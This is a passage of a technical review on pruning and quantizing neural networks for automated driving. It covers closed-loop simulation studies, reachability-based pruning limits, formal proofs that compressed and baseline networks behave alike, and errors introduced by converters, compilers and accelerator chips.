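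- The question test, LingoQA, asks 500 questions about short driving clips. A model that always answered "yes" would get 37.6% of them right.

| Ranking used | Parameters removed | Open-loop error | Closed-loop score, random scenes | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0% | 0.84 m | 0.750 | 73.2% |
| Explanation only | 24.0% | 1.58 m | 0.660 | 30.2% |
| Path only | 24.0% | 1.01 m | 0.783 | 37.0% |
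| Both | 24.0% | 0.95 m | 0.828 | 68.8% |
| Explanation only | 30.0% | 5.15 m | 0.279 | 27.0% |
| Path only | 30.0% | 2.82 m | 0.551 | 1.6% |
| Both | 30.0% | 1.24 m | 0.866 | 47.4% |

At 24.0%, the model pruned to protect only the path still drove well, but it did no better on the questions than answering "yes" every time. In one case it reported no traffic light when the light was green. At 30.0%, its driving deteriorated too. Protecting only the explanation preserved neither driving nor scene understanding. That model could still reproduce much of the baseline's explanatory text. Kim and colleagues think it failed the questions because they had measured importance only on that kind of text.

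The simulated drives also show that a correct explanation is poor evidence of safe driving. In one scene, the explanation-only model and a model pruned by another method both generated explanations that described stopping behind a stationary queue, but drove into it. In another, a traffic light changed from green to red. The baseline and the model pruned with both rankings stopped at the line, but the explanation-only model crossed it at 11.7 metres per second after the light had turned amber.

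### Better scores with fewer parameters

The 39.4% model starts from the 24.0% model and also removes 93.75% of the channels in the action expert, where a tenth of the channels held about 98% of the measured importance. Its vision-language part is therefore larger than that of the 30.0% model. These are the results for the combined ranking, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Baseline | 24.0% removed | 30.0% removed | 39.4% removed |
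|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop error (m) | 0.84 (0.77–0.92) | 0.95 (0.87–1.03) | 1.24 (1.13–1.36) | 0.95 (0.87–1.04) |
| Closed-loop score, random scenes | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) |
| Closed-loop score, hard scenes | 0.51 (0.44–0.59) | 0.60 (0.52–0.67) | 0.65 (0.57–0.73) | 0.60 (0.52–0.68) |
| Runs with an at-fault collision, of 500 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
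| Runs that left the road, of 500 | 74 | 58 | 53 | 65 |
| Questions right (%) | 73.2 (69.4–76.8) | 68.8 (64.4–73.0) | 47.4 (42.8–52.0) | – |

The run counts are calculated from the published rates. Kim and colleagues do not report a separate question-answering score for the 39.4% model, but its vision-language part is the same as the 24.0% model's, so its answers should also be the same.

The collision estimates are imprecise. Two runs of the same scene tended to end alike, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.92, so by the formula for grouped items given earlier, 500 runs provide only as much information as about 260 to 315 independent ones. Over all 250 scenes, the 24.0% model's at-fault collision rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than the baseline's, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The baseline rate was 3.6%, so pruning could have raised at-fault collisions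 by more than a third.

The gain in the closed-loop score is too large to be due to chance. The 30.0% model gained 0.116 on random scenes (0.072 to 0.162), even though its open-loop error had risen by almost half and it answered far fewer questions correctly. Deleting half the heads and channels in every layer of the vision-language part is unlikely to have made the model a better driver.

The scoring does not seem to explain the gap between the baseline and the 24.0% model. The simulator stops counting progress once the vehicle is more than 4 metres from the recorded path, and the model gets no route instructions. In one scene, the baseline turned right at a junction where the human driver had gone straight on, and scored only 0.360. But Kim and colleagues found that this rule lowered the scores of both models by about the same amount on the random scenes, 0.037 for the baseline and 0.039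 for the 24.0% model. Adding the lost progress back leaves the gap unchanged at 0.08.

Another possible reason is that the open-loop error counts only the best of six paths, which rewards variety, while a vehicle can follow only one. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) sped up the same driving model by quantizing it and making other changes. The best-of-six error rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres, but the single-path error fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres. They suggest that retraining had made the predictions less variable. Pruning might have a similar effect, but Kim and colleagues report only best-of-six errors, so this remains a guess. Until someone explains the gain, it would be unwise to treat it as evidence that the pruned model is safer.

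A model can also have a lower failure rate because it covers less of the route and so has fewer chances to fail. On the hard scenes, a model pruned with the Wanda rule left the road in 14% of runs, compared with 26.5% for the baseline. But its average progress score was at most 0.51 in the runs where it neither left the road nor caused a collision. Engineers therefore need to read failure rates together with progress.

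### Setting a pruning limit from the controller

In *Controller-aware Perception Neural Network Pruning for CPS Safety Optimization*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) calculated a range of states that a vehicle could reach, rather than simulating one sequence of events at a time, and used that range to decide how far to prune. (CPS stands for cyber-physical system, a machine that software controls through sensors and motors.) They pruned a YOLOv8 detector trained on the KITTI driving dataset and used a simple formula to estimate how far away each object was, based on the size of its bounding box.

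Pruning affects the controller through the network's distance error and the time it needs for each image. The distance error is the average relative error over all objects, with a missed object counted as a 100% error. If a detector finds 90 of 100 objects with an average error of 6% and misses the other ten, the overall error is 15.4%. The time per image determines how often the controller can act. A pruned network is less accurate but faster, and which effect matters more depends on the vehicle.

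Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, such as all positions within 40 centimetres of the lane centre, and calculates every state the vehicle could be in one step later, given every measurement error within a bound. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. For a linear system, the rule is

X[k+1] = Φ X[k] ⊕ Γ U[k]

Here X[k] is the set of possible states at step k, and U[k] is the set of possible control commands. The matrices Φ and Γ describe how the vehicle responds, and ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The safety measure is the largest distance between any two states in the same X[k], over all steps.

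In a hypothetical example, a controller corrects half of the measured offset from the lane centre at each step, and the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. A car that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre is within 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres after one step and 0.25 metres after two, so the range of possible positions shrinks. If pruning raises the largest possible error to 0.6 metres, the limits become 0.5 and then 0.55 metres, approaching 0.6. With half a metre of clearance on each side, the car could then leave its lane.

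Chen and colleagues calculated this spread for errors from 0 to 100% and computing times from 1 to 500 milliseconds. For each of ten pruning methods, they then fitted a curve relating the amount of pruning to the spread. An engineer sets a maximum spread, and the software selects the smallest network that stays below it.

Tests of the method used mathematical models of a small-scale racing car and a cruise control system. For the racing car, each compression method cut the detector from about 68 million to 49 million parameters. Network slimming gave a spread of 8.5, below the limit of 9, while the other methods gave spreads from 490 to 258,083. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to safety, but an ordinary accuracy test would probably have caught the worst networks too. Three of them had exactly the same spread, which suggests that they no longer detected anything and had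 reached the maximum error of 100%.

The calculation doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case, because it uses an average error where the mathematics requires an upper bound. In the example above, the analysis would use an error of 15.4%, while the real controller's input would usually have a much smaller error and sometimes contain no detection at all. Chen and colleagues also left out partly hidden objects, a common cause of missed pedestrians. For the racing car, they took an error measured on distances to objects and applied it to the car's sideways position. The limit of 9 seems to be only a demonstration value, because they compare the spread with the width of a lane, and 9 metres is more than twice the width of a normal traffic lane.

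### Closed-loop tests of quantized models

Closed-loop studies of quantized driving models are rare, and most involve either very low precision or several changes at once. *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control* (2025) tested CILRS, an older camera-based driving model, in dense simulated traffic. With 4-bit weights and activations, the success rate in a familiar town and familiar weather fell from 82% to 34% after plain quantization and to 62% after ordinary quantization-aware training. With the paper's training method, it was 80%. In a new town with new weather, the rates were 68%, 29%, 48% and 68%, in the same order.

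The FlashDrive study also included a closed-loop test on 100 AlpaSim clips. Li and colleagues used 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations for the vision-language part but kept the action expert at 16 bits. The collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, while the rate of driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51. They give no confidence intervals, and with 100 clips the difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. They isolated the effect of quantization only in the open-loop test, where it was negligible.

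Both teams used the same simulator, but the same unpruned model left the road in 41% of clips in that study and in only 7% of runs on Kim and colleagues' random scenes. Closed-loop results depend so much on the choice of scenes and settings that they are useful mainly for comparisons within one setup.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, tested the model after every compression step. They used a simulated miniature robot car that had to follow a lane, avoid pedestrians, and stop at a stop line and drive on. They compressed only the small network that turns a description of the scene into speed and steering commands. The results changed at almost every step:

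- Removing 92% of its parameters made it fail all five driving tasks.
- Distillation from the original network recovered all five, but only when the training examples covered all of them evenly.
- Converting the recovered network to INT8 made it fail again at some of the tasks that require stopping and then driving on. Converting it to 16-bit floating point did no harm.
- Converting the original, unpruned network to INT8 did no harm either.

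INT8 quantization was therefore safe for the unpruned network but harmful for the pruned one. Irfan and colleagues also found that the compressed network's commands could stay within their tolerance for numerical agreement even as its driving got worse, so a back-to-back test of commands would have missed the problem. The result is a warning about combining compression methods, but it doesn't provide failure rates for real vehicles, because the network is tiny and the perception part was unchanged.

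Results for robot arms suggest similar caution. *VLAQuantBench* (2026) tested four robot models on four sets of simulated tasks. Storing only the weights in 8 bits barely changed their success rates. When the activations also used 8 bits, three models did about as well as before, but the fourth's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

None of these studies isolates the case that matters most here, an 8-bit object detector in an otherwise unchanged driving system. Engineers could test it by running the same scenes with the baseline and the compressed detector, then counting the scenes in which only the baseline leads to a collision and those in which only the compressed detector does.

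### Limits of simulation

Rendered images differ from camera images, and compression may make that difference matter more. Camera noise did some of the greatest damage to the pruned and quantized detectors described earlier, so a simulator that renders cleaner images than a real camera could hide that damage. To check for this, engineers can run the original and compressed networks on recorded frames and on rendered versions of the same frames. If churn is much lower on the rendered frames, the simulator is too easy a test.

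Simulated road users may not behave as real ones would. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded traffic, other road users don't react to the tested vehicle, and the paper acknowledges that this limits its value for studying interaction. If a compressed network makes the vehicle hesitate, a real driver behind might brake, but a replayed car would run into it. Conversely, simulated drivers that are more careful than real ones can avoid collisions that the tested vehicle would have caused on the road.

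The test software can also mask errors. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark of 220 routes, overrides the driving model and steers towards the next route point. A compressed model could therefore steer badly without losing points.

Comparisons with real vehicles are scarce. The car maker Xiaomi reports in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) that its simulator ranked six versions of a driving model in the same order as road tests did, both for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. The absolute correlations were 0.88 and 0.84, but with only six models, the 95% interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A simulator that can rank clearly different models may still be unable to detect a small loss from compression. A later section covers the standard for showing that a simulation is credible.

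Rare events are the hardest to cover. If a compressed network completes 300 independent scenes without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 1% per scene at 95% confidence. Engineers can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this, but only for situations they have thought of. A compressed network may fail in scenes that were left out because the baseline handled them without trouble. A back-to-back test of the two networks on a large archive of unlabelled recordings can reveal some of these scenes, because every frame on which the networks disagree is a candidate for simulation.

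## Proofs that two networks behave alike

A formal proof can cover every input in a defined region, whereas tests on recorded images or in simulation cover only the inputs that engineers run. If 15 pixels of a greyscale image can each vary by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, they can form almost three billion billion different images. That is too many to test, but a program called a verifier can calculate with ranges of brightness and reach a conclusion about all of them at once.

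### Definitions of similar behaviour

In these definitions, f(x) is the baseline network's output for input x, f′(x) is the compressed network's output, and X is the region of inputs.

- Error bound: |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X. If the networks have several outputs, this has to hold for each of them.
- Top-1 equivalence: for every x in X, both networks give their highest score to the same class.
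- Probabilistic error bound: |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for at least a share γ of X. With γ = 0.9999, the difference may exceed ε in one ten-thousandth of the region.

A tight enough error bound implies top-1 equivalence. If compression changes each class's score by at most ε, the top class cannot change when it leads by more than 2ε, because its score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε. In Cha and colleagues' classifier, an error bound of 1.5 would require a lead of more than 3. This would guarantee the same top class for an image with the average lead on clean images (3.78), but not for one with the average lead on corrupted images (2.05).

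For a detector, the confidence threshold matters instead. If the threshold is 0.50 and a proof shows that compression changes confidence by at most 0.01, the compressed network will still detect every pedestrian that the baseline network scores at 0.51 or more. It could miss those scored between 0.50 and 0.51.

### One neuron

Suppose a neuron computes f(x) = ReLU(0.73x + 0.1), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and x lies between 0 and 1. Quantization rounds the weight 0.73 to 0.75, so the compressed neuron computes f′(x) = ReLU(0.75x + 0.1).

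One way to bound the error is to calculate each neuron's output range separately. The baseline neuron's output lies between 0.1 and 0.83, and the compressed neuron's between 0.1 and 0.85. Pairing the lowest value of one with the highest of the other gives a difference between 0.1 − 0.85 = −0.75 and 0.83 − 0.1 = 0.73. These bounds are correct but useless, because the same method would give −0.73 to 0.73 even if quantization had changed nothing.

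Those extremes cannot occur, because both neurons receive the same x. Both sums are positive throughout the range, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the difference is

f(x) − f′(x) = (0.73x + 0.1) − (0.75x + 0.1) = −0.02x

which lies between −0.02 and 0. Tracking the difference itself reduces the worst-case error from 0.75 to 0.02.

### Tracking the difference through a network

Differential verification repeats this calculation layer by layer. *ReluDiff* (2020), by Paulsen, Wang and Wang, does so for two networks with the same layout. Suppose the neuron's output is h in the baseline network and h′ in the compressed one, and the next layer multiplies it by W and W′ respectively. The new difference is

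Wh − W′h′ = (W − W′)h + W′(h − h′)

The term with W − W′ is the error this layer adds, and the other term is the error it receives from the previous layer. If quantization changes W from 1.4 to 1.5, the added error lies between −0.083 and −0.01, and the received error lies between −0.03 and 0. The total therefore lies between −0.113 and −0.01, and these bounds are exact in this case. Computing a separate range for each network and subtracting them would give −1.135 to 1.012.

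When a neuron's sum is positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others, ReLU makes the calculation harder and the verifier needs a safe approximation. *ReluDiff* then keeps only the lowest and highest possible difference, not how the difference depends on the input. If two neurons both have a difference of −0.02x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the errors cancel. A verifier that keeps only the range from −0.02 to 0 for each difference would still allow for an error of 0.02 in either direction. *NeuroDiff* (2020), from largely the same team, bounds the difference with linear functions instead, which gives tighter results.

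If the bounds are still too wide, the verifier can split the region and check each part separately. Fewer neurons change sign within a smaller region, which makes the bounds tighter. The number of parts can grow quickly, so the check may not finish within the time limit, which was 30 minutes per problem in the *ReluDiff* experiments.

Engineers can also merge the two networks into one that outputs their exact difference, and then analyse it with tools made for single networks. Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, did this for a randomly generated network with one input and three hidden layers of 50 neurons. They truncated its weights to four decimal places, which changed no weight by more than 0.0001, and computed a guaranteed upper bound on the error of 0.5008. They note that this is very small compared with the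 range of the network's outputs. Merging loses no information, but a tool that tracks only simple ranges has the same problem as the separate bounds above, and more precise tools need more computation.

### Rounded activations

*ReluDiff* and *NeuroDiff* can handle rounded weights, but an integer network also rounds its activations. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extended the approach to such networks. Its verifier allows for a rounding error of up to half a step in either direction at every hidden neuron. It also covers clamping at the highest code, which raises the number of cases per neuron from 9 to 18.

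If the resulting range lies within ±ε, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the software encodes both networks and a violation of the bound as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver searches for an input that meets all the conditions. If it finds one, the networks differ by more than ε on that input, and if it shows that none exists, the bound holds. Given enough time, the solver always reaches one of these results, but this stage is usually much slower than calculating the range.

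An example in the paper shows why both stages are useful. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with 4-bit weights and activations. For a region of 49 possible inputs, the quick stage puts the error between −0.245 and 0.118. Calculating all 49 cases gives a true range of −0.152 to 0.002. If ε is 0.2, the bound holds, but the solver has to prove it because the quick stage's range extends below −0.2.

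For a smaller region of nine inputs, the largest error is 0.067. If only the weights were rounded, it would be 0.044, so a verifier that ignored the rounding of activations would understate the error by about a third.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks of 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantized to between 4 and 10 bits. Some classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and others came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved many more cases by tracking the difference between the two networks directly than by computing each network's range separately and subtracting, and the solver resolved many of the rest. For classifiers, they bound only the change in the score of the class that the baseline network chose. Another class's score could rise by more than ε, so the proof does not guarantee that both networks choose the same class.

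### Searching for a bit width

Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, use a verifier during quantization instead of after it. Their software looks for the smallest number of bits per layer that preserves top-1 equivalence, by repeating two steps:

- A search algorithm proposes between 2 and 52 bits for each layer. The quantized network must choose the same class as the baseline on a list of example inputs.
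- A verifier looks for an input in the region on which the two networks choose different classes. If it finds one, the software adds it to the list and searches again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the search ends.

The ACAS Xu networks needed 5 to 14 bits, depending on the layer. Two small digit classifiers needed only 3 or 4 bits, but the verifier finished only when at most ten of an image's 784 pixels could vary. It ran out of time when all 784 could vary. Every completed run succeeded with its first proposal, so the experiments don't show whether feeding back counterexamples helps.

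Such a proof can cover only a small part of a network's possible inputs. The verifier proved that a network for sorting iris flowers into three species was equivalent to its quantized version, even though quantization had reduced its accuracy from 93.3% to 83.3%. The proof was still valid because it covered only the regions around three flowers, one of each species. On the smaller digit classifier, quantization with a proof reduced accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 0.7 points for a conventional method that provides no proof.

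### Allowing rare exceptions

A worst-case proof fails if a single input in the region breaks the bound. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, March 2026) instead calculates a lower limit on the share of the region where the bound holds. It handles both quantization and pruning.

Pruning neurons leaves the two networks with layers of different sizes, which differential verification cannot compare directly. SimCert replaces each deleted neuron with a dummy neuron that always outputs zero. This zero-padding makes the layer sizes match without changing the pruned network's results. At a deleted neuron, the difference between the networks is the baseline neuron's whole output. If pruning removed the neuron in the earlier example, the difference would be between 0.1 and 0.83, compared with −0.02 to 0 after quantization.

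SimCert's pruning calculation assumes that the remaining neurons keep their original weights, but fine-tuning changes them. The layer formula above could account for those changes, though they would widen the bounds. Li and colleagues don't describe a test with a fine-tuned network.

The verifier next calculates a pair of linear functions of the input, one below the true difference and one above it throughout the region. It then treats the inputs as random and independent, for example evenly spread over the region. The error can exceed ε only where the upper function is above ε or the lower function is below −ε, so

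γ ≥ 1 − P(upper function > ε) − P(lower function < −ε)

An earlier method for single networks, PROVEN, limits such probabilities with Hoeffding's inequality. For a quantity Z with mean μ whose values span a range K, it is

P(Z − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / K²)

SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of the variance σ² and the largest deviation from the mean, M:

P(Z − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

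Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the values, so its bound must hold even if they all sit at the two ends. Evenly spread values have only a third of that variance, and Bernstein's inequality can give a tighter bound for them because it uses the variance.

Li and colleagues give an example with one input evenly spread between −1 and 1, a lower function of 0.09x − 0.45, an upper function of 0.03x + 0.40 and ε = 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the error bound for at least 13.9% of inputs and Bernstein's for at least 23.6%. Both figures are very pessimistic, because the bound holds for at least 77.8%. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, which is 22.2% of inputs. The exact calculation is harder with many inputs, but the example suggests that much of the pessimism comes from the inequalities rather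 than the networks.

### Certified radii

The certified radius is the furthest that the selected inputs can vary in either direction while the guarantee still holds. In tests on digit classifiers in which 15 pixels could vary, with γ set to 99.99%, using Bernstein's inequality increased the average radius from 0.021 to 0.032 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, and from 0.012 to 0.017 for one with four such layers. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in these experiments, so a radius of 0.032 corresponds to about 8 of 255 brightness levels.

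Li and colleagues also tested 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons each. Bernstein's inequality gave a narrower range for the share of inputs within the error bound, and its advantage was greatest at the strictest value of ε.

Their largest network had five layers of 2,048 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 images, in which 30 pixels could vary. The column for every input comes from *NeuroDiff*:

| Share pruned | ε | Radius, every input | Radius, 99.99% of inputs (Hoeffding) | Radius, 99.99% of inputs (Bernstein) |
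|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The radius is larger at 15% pruning than at 10%, but the team allowed a larger error at 15%, so the table cannot show how pruning alone affects similarity. Accepting exceptions made the radius 9 to 20% larger than in the worst-case proof. A safety engineer might reasonably prefer the slightly smaller region with no exceptions. The pruning was mild compared with the Valeo network described earlier, which lost 71% of its weights.

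### Training a network so that proofs survive compression

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) presents CACTUS, a training method that aims to keep a network choosing the correct class when pixels change slightly, even after compression. The proofs apply to the compressed network alone. Xu and Singh measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change up to a set size per pixel can alter the class.

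To prepare for pruning, each training step evaluates the full network and a copy with 25, 50 or 75% of its weights removed, then adjusts the weights to improve both. To prepare for quantization, each step finds the most harmful small change to the weights and trains the network to withstand it. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a quantization step, so a network that withstands every change up to that size also withstands weight quantization. The search is approximate, so the guarantee comes from verifying the finished network.

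These are the results for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier when every pixel may change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. SABR is an earlier training method that also aims for certified accuracy but doesn't account for compression.

| Number format | SABR, accuracy | SABR, certified accuracy | CACTUS, accuracy | CACTUS, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 52.4% | 35.1% | 51.3% | 32.7% |
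| 16-bit floating point | 45.4% | 12.1% | 48.2% | 31.9% |
| 8-bit integers | 42.2% | 1.1% | 49.4% | 28.8% |

The collapse of SABR's certified accuracy may not be typical. Conversion to 16 bits lowered that network's ordinary accuracy by 7 points but was almost harmless in the classifier and detector studies described earlier. Something about this conversion was therefore probably unusual. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, quantizing a SABR-trained ResNet-18 to 8 bits reduced its certified accuracy only from 18.7% to 16.5%. CACTUS reached 17.3% after quantization, so its advantage over SABR was much smaller there.

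Training for certification lowers ordinary accuracy considerably. The networks in the table classify only about half the images correctly, while the ordinary classifiers that Mitra and colleagues pruned scored above 90% on the same dataset. Training for one kind of compression also gave limited protection against another. The certified accuracy of a CACTUS network trained only for pruning fell from 34.8% to 21.6% after 8-bit quantization. Xu and Singh also trained a network for both kinds of compression, but they report results only for applying each separately.

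### How far the guarantees reach

The largest network compared in these similarity studies is a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. It has about 10,000 neurons and 23 million weights, about nine times as many weights as the unpruned Valeo network. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a camera network is to verify, because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image and the verifier has to track the result at every position. One layer with 32 channels at a resolution of 640 by 480 produces almost 10 million values, about a thousand times the number of neurons in the CIFAR-10 classifier.

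Matos and colleagues say the verifier is the main bottleneck in their method. For ResNet-18, Xu and Singh had to switch to a faster verifier that never proves a false claim but can fail to prove a true one. None of these studies tested an object detector.

The regions are also small compared with the changes in a driving scene. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a bright wall, the pixels along the coat's edge change by far more than 3%. A proof about one video frame may therefore not cover the next. Like an ordinary test, a set of such proofs depends on which images the engineers chose, although each proof also covers a small region around its image.

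SimCert's probabilities need careful interpretation because γ is the share of an artificial region that the guarantee covers, and every pixel in that region varies independently. On the road, a headlight or a break in the clouds brightens neighbouring pixels together. When 30 pixels vary independently, all of them brighten in only about one input in a billion. A guarantee for 99.99% of the region allows exceptions in one input in 10,000, so it could fail for every image in which all 30 pixels brighten. The statistical equivalence tests described earlier instead use samples of real data.

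A proof also applies only to the arithmetic that the verifier models. Matos and colleagues check code that calculates in double precision and rounds only the weights and biases. Zhang and colleagues model integer rounding and clamping, but only with scales that are powers of two.

Even the rule for rounding halves can affect whether a proof holds. In the nine-input example, one hidden value is exactly 2.5 before rounding. Rounding it up to 3 gives a maximum error of 0.067. A chip that rounds halves to the nearest even number would store 2, which raises the maximum error to 0.071, so a proof for ε = 0.07 would not hold for that chip. Engineers can guard against this by proving a tighter bound than they need and separately limiting how far the chip's results can differ from the model.

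A compressed network that is proven equivalent to its baseline repeats every error the baseline makes on the inputs the proof covers. If the baseline misses a pedestrian behind a parked car, a compressed network that is equivalent on that image misses the same pedestrian. Matos and colleagues explicitly assume that the baseline is safe. Repeating the baseline's errors is useful where engineers have good evidence about the baseline, because safety measures designed around its known failures still apply. But requiring equivalence would reject a compressed network that had learned to find the pedestrian.

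Proofs are most practical for small networks with a few physical inputs. ACAS Xu has five, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, so a verifier could in principle divide the whole operating range into parts and check each one. A small driving controller, like the one Irfan and colleagues compressed, is a more realistic candidate for proof than a camera network. For larger networks, a failed proof can still help if the verifier returns an input where the two networks disagree, because engineers can examine it and add it to back-to-back tests.

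## What goes wrong on the way to the vehicle's chip

The proofs and many of the tests described so far apply to a network before it is converted and compiled for the vehicle's chip. A wrong setting or a software bug at either step can change what the vehicle detects, and so can the chip's arithmetic or a memory error during driving.

### Measuring the loss in two steps

AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology* is a chip maker's guide to finding out where a network loses accuracy. It covers networks that run on the company's neural processing units, which are accelerators built for this kind of arithmetic. Engineers measure the same score on the same test data three times:

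- The full-precision score comes from the baseline network on an ordinary processor or graphics card.
- The quantized score comes from the quantized network, also on an ordinary processor or graphics card.
- The accelerator score comes from the compiled network on the accelerator.

The method's two baselines are the full-precision score and the quantized score. The gap between them is the loss from quantization, and the gap between the quantized score and the accelerator score is the loss from the compiler, the settings and the accelerator. Suppose the accelerator scores 3 points below the full-precision network. Quantization may account for 2 of those points or only 0.5. Without the quantized score, engineers can't tell which, and they may spend weeks on compiler settings when the problem is a poor choice of calibration images.

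For the last step, AMD sets a fixed limit of 1 percentage point between the accelerator score and the quantized score. Users set their own limit for the quantization step before they start, and AMD's guide notes that a classifier might tolerate a larger loss than a safety-critical perception network. But the guide's detailed instructions also use 1 point for quantization. If an INT8 network loses more than that, engineers should improve the calibration images or keep some layers at higher precision.

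The 1-point limit is meant for finding faults and would be a weak acceptance test. A network that loses 1 point to quantization and another on the accelerator passes both steps, although it is 2 points below the baseline. Because the limit applies to an average, it also allows any number of new misses as long as new detections offset most of them. Engineers already run all three versions on the same data, so they only need to save the individual results to carry out a back-to-back test at each step.

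### The YOLOv8m case

AMD illustrates the method with YOLOv8m, a medium-sized object detector, on the COCO photographs. Engineers first converted the whole network to INT8. When the converted network ran on an ordinary processor, its mAP was close to zero. It missed most objects because quantization errors in post-processing pushed the confidences below the detection threshold. Post-processing consists of the final operations that calculate the confidences and join them to the box coordinates.

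The guide doesn't give the number ranges, but using one scale for both coordinates and confidences could explain the failure. In an image 640 pixels wide, coordinates run up to 640 and confidences only up to 1. An 8-bit scale covering both would have steps about 2.5 wide, so every confidence would round to zero.

The engineers then used mixed precision, leaving post-processing in 32-bit floating point and the rest of the network in INT8. This brought the score back to within 1 point of the full-precision score on the ordinary processor, but the score fell again by more than 1 point on the accelerator.

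AMD attributes the further loss to its compiler, which automatically converts any 32-bit part of the network to bfloat16 (BF16). This format covers about the same range as 32-bit floating point but keeps only two to three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4, so a box edge at pixel 603 moves to 604. An error of up to 2 pixels matters mainly for small, distant objects.

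The explanation is plausible, but the two baselines alone can't confirm it. Post-processing ran in 32-bit on the ordinary processor and in BF16 on the accelerator, so the last comparison changed the number format along with everything else that differs on the accelerator. Running post-processing in imitated BF16 on an ordinary processor, using the method the guide describes, would test the explanation directly. The guide gives no figures for the loss. The remaining choices were to accept the loss, run the whole network in a 16-bit format, move post-processing off the accelerator, or try quantization-aware training.

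Some failures are unrelated to compression. In another of AMD's examples, an INT8 version of YOLOv8 scored well with one program for running networks and poorly with another because a configuration file listed the wrong data types. Accuracy can also drop because the vehicle's software swaps the red and blue channels, resizes images differently, or uses a different threshold for discarding overlapping boxes.

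### The same network on different software and chips

Conversion without quantization can leave every decision unchanged, as it did in all 34 conversions in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* that stayed strictly in 32-bit floating point. NVIDIA's TensorRT converter allows a shortened number format by default even when engineers ask for 32 bits, and this changed 9 of one classifier's 7,854 decisions.

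The choice of converter mattered much more when the network was quantized. Converting the same trained EfficientNet classifier to INT8 changed 17% of its decisions with one converter's documented settings and 98% with another's. ResNet-50 was less affected, but two INT8 builds from the same converter, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed on 3.4% of test images, almost as often as the INT8 network disagreed with the original. A team that rebuilds its network with new calibration images therefore gets a network with different errors, and the old test results no longer describe it.

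The study also describes a quick check that uses 200 images, chosen before any conversion, on which the original network's top class has the smallest lead. On the full test set, 40 converted classifiers changed at least 0.5% of their decisions, and all 40 also changed their decision on at least one of these 200 images. A random set of 200 images caught 38 of the 40. For a detector, the equivalent would be objects that score just above or just below the confidence threshold.

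The same INT8 file can give different results on different chips. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one quantized ResNet-50 with fixed scales on several processors and compared their answers for 1,000 photographs. In 32-bit floating point, every pair of processors compared agreed on all 1,000. In INT8, two processors agreed on all 1,000 if they used the same code for integer arithmetic, but only on 958 to 965 if they did not. Average accuracy stayed the same. Adding integers is exact on any chip, so the differences come from the step that converts each sum back to 8 bits, where different code rounds differently.

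This disagreement matters for vehicles that run the same network on two different computers and compare the results to catch hardware faults. If the computers disagree on 4% of inputs when both are working correctly, a simple comparison will raise many false alarms, and one that tolerates more disagreement may miss real faults. Shin tested only one unit of each chip, and the 4% comes from a test of sorting photographs into a thousand classes, so the rate for a driving network needs to be measured separately.

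Accelerators with their own quantization tools can fail more severely. A Qualcomm accelerator did not use the scales in the file that Shin supplied, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The network still compiled and ran without an error message. The compiler for another accelerator, from DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file. Both chips worked when Shin used each manufacturer's quantization. Any accuracy test would reveal a drop that large, but only if engineers ran it on the accelerator itself.

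### Bugs in converters and compilers

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved bug reports for the two most widely used converters to the ONNX format. In 112 cases the converter crashed, which at least alerts the engineer. In 65 cases it produced a network that computed something different from the original. Almost three quarters of the bugs arose in the step where the converter replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

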